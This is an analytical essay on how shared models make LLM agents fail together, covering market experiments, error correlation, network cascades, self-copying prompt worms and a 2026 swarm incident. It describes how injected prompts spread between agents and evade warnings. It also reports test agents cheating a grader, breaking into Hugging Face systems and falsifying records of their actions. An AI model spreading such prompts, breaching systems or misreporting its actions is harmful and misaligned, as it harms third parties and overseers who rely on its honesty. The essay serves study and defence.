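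The researchers varied the share of traders that were language models from zero to 100%. Each market used only one model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini 2.0 model.

When the information was honest, adding language models to the market kept the price closer to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the gap between price and true value averaged 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but left the largest gap, because it traded most cautiously when it saw a mispriced asset.

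The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. When the comments were mixed and vague, the agents still did better than noise traders. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The price then strayed further from the true value as the share of language models rose. When every trader was a language model, the average error was five to seven times that of noise traders alone. Prices also became more volatile. Every order had pushed the price toward the true value when the comments were mixed, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when they were false.

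The error is surprisingly large, at least five times that of random trading. A price that stayed at 100 would miss the true value by 10 on average, and one that followed the false commentary exactly would miss by 20 to 30. This suggests that the agents pushed the price well beyond the level the commentary implied.

The experiment shows that agents that improve a market can damage it once they share a false belief. It provides weaker evidence about how easily they would come to share one, because the commentary told them what to do and the only contrary information in the market was the estimate that the commentary attacked. The all-model markets also had no better-informed traders who could profit by correcting the price. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on language-model traders, notes that no studies have yet examined how large numbers of such agents affect a market.

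### Why adding more models stops helping

Investors reduce risk by spreading their money across many bets, and averaging many estimates reduces error in a similar way. How well this works depends on how closely the errors are correlated. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity. Each model's error has variance v, a measure of how widely it scatters, and any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rv, all divided by n²:

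[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero but r stays. The average of m independent errors has variance v/m, so n correlated models are worth

m = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/r. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work on surveys by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965.

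With r = 0.78, three models are worth 1.17 independent ones, ten are worth 1.25, and a million are worth 1.28. Even an unlimited number would reduce the typical error by only 12%. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share, which averaging does not reduce.

In a large population, even a tiny correlation between agents' errors matters. If 10,000 agents have errors with a correlation of 0.01, those errors cancel out only as well as the errors of about 99 independent agents, and the combined error is typically ten times as large as it would be without the correlation. A test that compared two of these agents would probably not detect the correlation.

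Ross and colleagues measured r for trading decisions by giving seven models the same 64 scenarios separately. They removed the part of each decision that a gap between price and value could explain, then compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not bring it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so averaging even a large number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

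More capable pairs of models had more closely correlated remainders. The paper's title is based on this result but claims more than the evidence supports. The researchers showed that r rises with capability, but they did not show that r × v, the lower limit on risk, also rises. A better model could raise r and still reduce risk if its own errors shrank enough. The sample was also small. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and these are not independent because each model appears in six of them.

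### Measuring how often models fail together

The figure of 0.78 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the chance of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

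Some of the questions dated back to 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models got right with near certainty, and the average correlation without them was 0.78. This filter would miss an answer that only one or two of the models had learned. Spiro also estimated that the three models were equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, but the figure for three is about 1.2, and 1.3 is the limit as more models are added.

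A more serious problem is that both errors in each pair are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, neither has made a mistake, but their errors have a correlation of 1. Some of the 0.78 therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted, so the figure overstates how much the models share the same faults. It can still be used to calculate how much averaging reduces error, because averaging can't remove the effect of chance either. Spiro compares the figure with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, a range from earlier research that may not be comparable.

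The models in Spiro's study are old by 2026 standards, but *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a more recent paper on forecasting, also found high correlations among leading models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, largely avoided the problem of luck by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a second, harder set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

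Random picking is a weak baseline for how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A good model may rule out the absurd options and still choose the one plausible wrong answer. But an agent that relies on a second model to catch its mistakes gets no help when both choose the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not every rejection was a mistake.

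### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model is more accurate than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

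A small example shows how this works. Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to the firm that hires them. One of the ranking models in the paper, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let each such mistake multiply the probability by 0.5 for the human evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's expected gain from hiring is:

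| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm expects to earn more with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and expect $123,600 each. If both had kept their evaluators, they would have expected $124,100 each. When the algorithm overlooks the best candidate, it does so for both firms, but when one evaluator overlooks the best candidate, the other may still notice them. One of the two firms hires the best candidate 88.4% of the time when both use evaluators, compared with 87.3% when both use the algorithm.

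The loss here is only about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and a three-firm example with a loss of less than 1%. The paradox occurs only if the algorithm is just slightly better than the evaluators. If it is much better, both firms gain by sharing it. Under some ranking models, the paradox never occurs.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when any number of firms each choose a source of hiring advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. If the advice can violate the second condition without restriction, the firms' total can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. A shared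 algorithm that consistently underrates some good candidates would violate that condition.

Kim and colleagues' simulated job markets partly support the theory. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one model. They did best when each used one of the latest models, because the extra accuracy outweighed the fact that these models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs were also more likely to get one they wanted, because the applicants it favored could choose among several offers.

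### Whether mixing suppliers helps

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents propose portfolios, and warns that a shared model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several companies, along with ordinary programs that don't depend on a language model. A firm can do this for its own agents, but it has little reason to give up the best model just to make the whole market more varied.

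Models from different companies can still make the same errors. After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies on one set of questions, and 2 points more often on the other. Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of coming from the same company, but at most four of their 21 pairs did, so they could easily have missed an effect.

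Models from different companies can share vulnerabilities partly because companies train their models on one another's outputs, a practice called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) studied eight models from five suppliers and counted how many different attacks it took to make all of them give harmful answers. The average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of small models, shared vulnerability grew faster than individual vulnerability, so testing one model at a time would have understated the change.

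Measuring how models differ therefore makes more sense than counting suppliers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) did this for 38 models by compressing pairs of models' answers together with a file-compression program, which saves more space when the answers share more patterns. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible. Agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted this agreement.

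A less accurate model may be the best one to add if its errors differ from the others'. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its errors were the least like the others'. Averaging cancels more error when the models' errors are less correlated. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging two models' outputs at a correlation of 0.78 beats the better model alone only if the other's typical error is less than about 12% larger. At a correlation of 0.2, it can be up to about 54% larger.

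Software engineers have long had separate teams write the same program, then taken a vote among the programs' outputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs by different people often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers misread the specification in the same way. Voting can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a vote among three AI-written versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models brought less than half the improvement it would have if their errors had been independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts.

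Voting also does not always beat the best single model. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract chemical-hazard statements and took a majority vote. The vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly outperform the strongest. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

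Some shared mistakes come from gaps in the training data, and adding more models trained on the same data does not fill those gaps. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of a small group of qualified applicants who are missing from the data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the group, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. When an error instead comes from chance events during training, retraining on the same data can produce a model that avoids it.

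Agents can also make the same mistake because they read the same information. Ross and colleagues divide the unexplained part of an agent's behavior into components shared by its model family, shared by all agents in the same environment, and unique to the agent. If these made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance, two agents from the same family would have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families 0.3. Mixing families could then raise the limit on the effective number of independent agents from 1.4 to 3.3. But false commentary that reaches every agent increases the component they all share, so a market whose traders use models from many suppliers could still misprice an asset if they all believed the same false report.

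## Spread through a network: blackouts, banks and self-copying prompts

In a blackout, each failure helps to cause the next, whereas agents that share a model can fail together without any contact. Shortly after 3 a.m. on September 28, 2003, a power line in Switzerland shut down after electricity jumped from it to a tree. Its load shifted to other lines, and 24 minutes later a second line, hot and sagging, failed in the same way. The remaining lines into Italy cut out within seconds. Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity, and its own power stations could not make up the loss. Within three minutes, the whole country except Sardinia had lost power, affecting some 56 million people.

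### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the communication network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied such pairs of networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), using the Italian blackout as their example. In their model, every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Losing a power station therefore disables its partner communication node, which may cut off other communication nodes and disable their power stations, and so on.

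Suppose the links are random, with an average of k per node, and a fraction p of the nodes in one network survives the initial damage. Let P be the share still working when the cascade ends. A node has no link to the working part with probability e^(−kP), so for a single network

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP)).

In a linked pair, the node and its partner each need a link to the working part of their own network, so the probability of having one appears twice:

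P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

With four links per node, the two equations give these results:

| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes are gone. The pair looks only somewhat weaker until the damage reaches about 38.6%, then collapses completely.

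In a real power grid, electricity from a failed line shifts to other lines and can overload them, as it did in Switzerland, whereas nodes in the model fail only when they lose a connection. The European grid operators who investigated the blackout blamed overloaded lines, untrimmed trees and a slow response. Communication failures may have made the collapse worse, but they did not start it. Members of Buldyrev's team later showed that collapse in the model becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network.

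*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared the model with more detailed simulations of a power grid and its communication network. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communication network to limit the damage. The model shows that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular grid will fail.

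### When one contact is enough

Many diseases and computer viruses spread by simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough for transmission. Whether they spread widely depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of other agents that one affected agent affects.

Suppose an affected agent messages five others, and each has a 15% chance of adopting the message and sending it on. R is then 0.75, and the chain dies out. The same sum as for loop gain gives an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 cases in total, including the first. If the chance is 25%, R is 1.25, and each generation is on average a quarter larger than the one before, until there are fewer new agents left to reach.

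If a random share v of agents is immune, R falls to R × (1 − v), which is below 1 once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 50% when R is 2 and 95% when R is 20.

Hubs, which are agents with far more contacts than most, raise R even if the average number of contacts stays the same. Say every agent has four contacts and passes a message to each with probability q. An agent that received the message from one contact has three others to pass it to, so R = 3q. Now suppose 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 22, which still averages four. More than half of all links now lead to a hub, and a hub has 21 others to pass the message to, so

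R = q × (0.55 × 21 + 0.45 × 1) = 12q.

A message that one contact in ten accepts would die out in the first network and spread in the second. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points to a measure that works for networks of any shape, the spectral radius of the table of who influences whom. Hubs increase the spectral radius too.

### When agents wait for others

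People often adopt a new habit only after several of their friends have. Duncan Watts studied this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), in which each agent changes once a certain share of its neighbors have changed.

Suppose agents form a ring and each switches once half of its neighbors have. If each agent watches only the one on either side, a single switch eventually converts the whole ring. If each watches two on either side, a lone switcher is only one neighbor in four, so no other agent switches. But two adjacent switchers convert the agents next to them, and the change spreads around the whole ring. The extra links protect this ring against an isolated deviation but not against a small group, so a test with one faulty agent could wrongly suggest that the ring is safe.

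One neighbor rarely persuades a hub to change, but a hub that does change influences many others. Watts found that large cascades were less likely in his networks when some members had far more contacts than others.

Language models may behave differently, responding to the number of accounts that have shared a post as well as the fraction. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared the post if 2 out of 10 accounts had, but it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, if 20 out of 100 had. An agent following 20 accounts became more likely than not to share once roughly 30% of them had, while an agent following 152 needed only about 10%.

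Hubs were therefore easier to persuade than a fixed percentage would imply. This probably helps explain why large cascades generally needed fewer initial sharers in networks with hubs than in random networks with a similar average number of contacts.

Spread also depended on a post's content. Agents with three contacts shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time after one contact had shared it, but shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. In a sparse network, the gun-rights post spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while the other posts spread only in proportion to how many agents started with them. All the agents ran on one small model, had no memory and were told to maximize engagement, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

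### When links share out losses

Banks lend to one another, and these loans can contain a failure or spread it. Suppose ten banks each have $10 million of capital to absorb losses. One goes bankrupt and cannot repay $45 million it owes the others.

If the banks lend in a ring, the failed bank owes everything to one lender. That lender loses $45 million, fails, and leaves $35 million of its own debts unpaid. Three more banks fail before the remaining loss is small enough for the next one to absorb. If every bank lends equally to every other, nine lenders lose $5 million each and all of them survive. But if the first bank leaves $99 million unpaid, each of the nine loses $11 million and they all fail. A third arrangement splits the banks into two separate groups of five, with equal lending inside each group.

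| Unpaid debt | Further failures in the ring | If everyone lends to everyone | In two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $99 million | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved a general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). Dense lending makes the system more stable when shocks are small and more fragile when they are large. A long period without failures is therefore weak evidence that a densely linked system is safe, because every shock so far may have been small.

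A hub bank can absorb the failure of a small borrower, but its own failure hits all its lenders at once. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May compared such banks to the "super-spreaders" who pass a disease to unusually many people, and argued that they should hold larger capital buffers. They also pointed out that a failing bank can harm banks that haven't lent to it, because selling its assets in a hurry lowers the value of similar assets they hold.

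### Self-copying prompts in 2024

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the early internet. A self-copying prompt spreads in a similar way but is written in ordinary language. It leads an agent to follow an instruction and to pass the prompt on to other agents.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi named their 2024 demonstration, Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. It spread among AI email assistants that stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that malicious prompts could copy themselves between cooperating agents. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an altered image instead of text. In simulations of up to a million agents that met in pairs, the image spread from one agent's memory to almost all the agents.

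These demonstrations used simplified settings and models that are now obsolete. Many agents now keep notes between sessions, exchange files and run programs, so a prompt can persist after the conversation that introduced it and do more damage.

### A reproduction number of 21 to 32

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying prompt on OpenClaw, free software for running personal AI agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. A trial succeeded if the prompt survived a restart, carried out its task and tried to spread. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

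The team then projected what would happen among 40,000 agents if each met five others per cycle of interaction and owners cleaned up 5% of the infected agents per cycle. If s is the success rate, one infected agent becomes 1 + 5s infected agents after a cycle, before any cleanup. If c is the share that owners clean up, 1 − c of the infected agents remain. Zhang and colleagues used logarithms to turn both figures into continuous rates and divided one by the other:

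R = ln(1 + 5s) / [−ln(1 − c)].

When c is 0.05, the denominator is 0.051. The numerator is 1.10 for Kimi and 1.65 for Minimax, so R is 21 and 32, respectively. In the model, cleaned agents can catch the prompt again, so the infection settles where new cases balance cleanups, with 1 − 1/R of the population infected, or 95–97%.

If owners clean up 50% of infected agents per cycle, the denominator becomes 0.693. R then falls to 1.6 for Kimi and 2.4 for Minimax, and the infection settles at 37% and 58% of agents. Zhang and colleagues concluded that frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. In their model, owners would have to clean up more than 67% of infected agents per cycle to bring R below 1 for Kimi, and more than 81% for Minimax.

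R fell by a factor of more than 13 with no change to the prompt or the models. The range of 21 to 32 therefore comes mostly from assuming that infected agents go unnoticed for about 20 cycles on average. Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates but assumed the number of contacts, the cleanup rate and free mixing among agents. They also use the label R₀ for the number of new infections per cycle, 5s, which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2 and ignores recovery.

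The measured rates include up to three attempts on each target. First attempts succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. With one attempt per contact and 50% cleanup, R for Kimi would be 1.07, barely enough to keep the infection going.

Repeated attempts also helped less than the projection implies. The prompt succeeded against GLM-5, another of the models, 48% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured figure was 56%. This is probably because some versions of the attack nearly always worked on GLM-5 and others rarely did, so repeating a failed version achieved little. The projection treats every new contact as an independent chance and may therefore overstate the spread.

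The success rate understates the spread in one respect, though, because some agents refused to carry out the prompt's harmful task but still passed the prompt on. Agents running Kimi tried to pass it on in 55% of trials, but only 40% of trials counted as successes.

Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because ordinary messages would compete for attention and people might notice something odd. They also found that the prompt succeeded less often when agents passed it on in their own words (74% of steps) than when they directed others to a fixed copy (86–96%).

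A self-copying prompt that usually fails can still spread if enough agents read it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculated from published test results that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel read by ten agents, even if all ten ran on the leading model that best resisted hidden instructions. If each affected agent reaches ten new readers, R is above 1 whenever the prompt affects more than one reader in ten.

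### Estimating the spread from simulated offices

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimated R without assuming a contact rate. It simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not talk to one another, but their users exchanged reports and other files. An assistant that read an infected file might remember the attacker's goal and write it into later files.

The largest simulations had 30 assistants each, and the attacker gave infected files to three of them. Assistants infected early on each spread the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This is far below 21, but it was enough to infect 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running the two most susceptible models. The number of infected assistants rose steadily, by about one every two time steps, because assistants rarely came across infected files. Those that read one adopted the goal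 at least 69% of the time with every model tested.

Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. The top three were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation.

Such unevenness makes outbreaks harder to predict. If half the infected agents infect nobody and the other half infect four each, R is 2, but an outbreak that starts with one agent still dies out 54% of the time. A company could therefore see several attacks fail and wrongly conclude that its agents are immune.

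The attack also persisted in the files. In one simulation, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections, and it was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have helped for long, because the next infected file it read could have infected it again.

The main version of the attack relied on a server that the attacker controlled, so restricting which servers assistants can contact would block it. An ordinary text classifier also caught every infected memory, but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Because some files are shared more widely than others, defenders could gain an advantage by checking the most widely shared ones first.

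Using different agent software does not guarantee protection either. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) spread a prompt across three steps between different agent systems without adapting it to each one. They also proposed a defense that stops an agent from storing an outsider's text, rereading it later and then acting on it with full permissions. They proved that it prevents this kind of spread if its rules are enforced throughout.

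### Whether the spread is easy to stop

Anderson called the spread of misaligned ideas between agents "currently easy to mitigate", based on *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The team used a language model to write and improve prompts that carried either an ideology or a request for an action, keeping those that spread best. In one setting, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so a prompt could survive only in files the agents saved.

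A self-copying prompt spreads at a growing rate when each infected agent meets, on average, more than 1/p new agents, where p is the chance of passing the prompt on at each meeting. For prompts that requested an action, p was 55% once the prompt had reached the file that set the agent's basic instructions, so an average of two meetings with new agents would have been enough.

A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves brought the infection rate close to zero, and it still worked when the team tried to develop prompts to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the prompt. Agents with a task to do were less likely to spread the prompts, mostly because they got distracted. Harmful ideologies generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the prompts that requested an action.

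Ideas often changed as they spread. One prompt about American dominance turned into one about concern for the type of computer the agents were running on. An attacker who tries to spread a specific belief to many agents may therefore end up spreading something else.

The same method failed to produce a successful prompt in a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts but no clear success. They judged the risk "real but currently limited". Since they developed their prompts mainly on two small models, a more determined attacker might do better.

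Zhang and colleagues found warnings much less effective. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and explicit instructions to protect the agent's own settings reduced it to 37%. Differences in the models and warnings may explain some of the gap. The attack worked best when it arrived through add-on software that the agent had a reason to install. Even with the strongest warning, half of those attacks succeeded.

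A sandbox, which keeps an agent's changes away from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. OpenClaw included one, but none of the 50 user backups and active deployments the team found online had it switched on. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the harmful task but not the spread, so an owner who saw no damage might not realize an agent was still infecting others.

I would therefore treat "easy to mitigate" as a statement about the available tools, not about the agents now in use.

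 Owners can stop this kind of spread with software they already have, but many of them leave it switched off.

Self-copying prompts can also arise without an outside attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described such prompts emerging while it trained its own models against attacks, though the company saw no effects outside simulated tools. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful goals and found that the agents could pass these goals to later, normal agents through saved notes. Having another model check the notes reduced the share of runs in which this happened from 71% to 34%.

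### Routes that are harder to filter

A filter can look for text that tells agents to copy it, but some influences contain no such text. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how unrelated text, such as a particular number, can make a language model favor a particular animal. They made one agent favor such a number and had it start a conversation that passed along a chain of six agents.

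The first agent became 427 times as likely as usual to name the lion as its favorite animal, on average across ten numbers. The sixth was still about three times as likely, although no message in the counted conversations mentioned lions. Part of this effect came from simply talking about numbers. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

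The team also chose numbers that made the first agent more or less truthful. Two agents further along, the average difference in accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points. These experiments used small, old models, and the effect weakened along the chain. For now, this method is a much weaker way to spread harmful behavior than a prompt that agents copy word for word, which can stay just as strong as it spreads.

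Anderson nevertheless expects this route to be much harder to filter or monitor. That seems likely, because a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find none. But Weckbecker and colleagues inferred from the content of the messages that the influence would evade filters, and did not report testing it against a real one.

Agents can also pick up harmful behavior from work that another agent has left unfinished. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested four model setups on 20 scenarios. The agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited a harmful task already under way. When asked directly to do the same harm, they did it 5 to 45 percentage points less often than when they inherited the task.

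An agent that rarely starts harmful work may therefore readily continue it once it is under way, and a test that gives agents only fresh tasks would miss this. In contagion terms, first cases could be rare while R is high. Wu and colleagues did not show a complete outbreak, and they presented the harmful work as part of the agent's own history, which is probably more persuasive than a message from a stranger. The next section gives evidence from outside such tests, describing swarms in which cheating spread without an attacker.

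## Two agent swarms of 2026 in which cheating spread

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research.

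### How the message board grew

An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some searched a store of software packages that all the agents could use, where they noticed traces of one another. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the store, and others replied.

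Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so the number of agents had doubled about every half hour. At that rate, about 2,800 agents would have joined by the sixth hour, but only 76 had. Many of the later arrivals came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. The total therefore depended on how many agents OpenAI launched as well as how fast news of the board spread.

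By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. At first they often asked for help, but later they mostly shared ideas, especially about how to cheat. One agent became a hub, sending about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

The agents did much of this work because they misunderstood how they would be graded. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task, and they could have passed immediately by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the code, which OpenAI's version did not do. They spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They exchanged thousands of messages without correcting the error, probably because an agent shut down once it submitted an answer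 and could not easily report what had happened.

### Why agents joined the attack

Between July 10 and 13, many agents used exposed login details and security flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems in search of information about the grader, and some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, another confirmed it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join. Participation soon passed 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some took part only briefly.

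Wijk and colleagues had an AI model identify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining login details or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
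| Following an assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had a reason connected with their own tasks, and far fewer mentioned orders or helping others. These counts probably understate the board's influence, since agents also discussed the grader and learned about the attack there. The counts are also rough. The researchers did not check them in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was one of the two models in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analyzing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

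Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to give the others information, and in a few cases other agents pressed them to do it. In the commons experiments, by contrast, agents often took more than their share.

Objections rarely changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

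### Why the activity fell

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. They came from two batches with different starting times, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but nobody has established the cause. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because they had learned little about the grader from the attack. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

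The fall in activity is therefore poor evidence that the swarm could correct itself. Agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network and had gained control of a research cluster by July 19, when a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that on June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier message board but decided that the test did not need to stop.

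### Thirty-four fake proofs in 27 minutes

Google DeepMind reported a smaller episode in September 2026, in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared list of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, some simple and others unsolved. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would earn no credit. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically published every proof the checker accepted.

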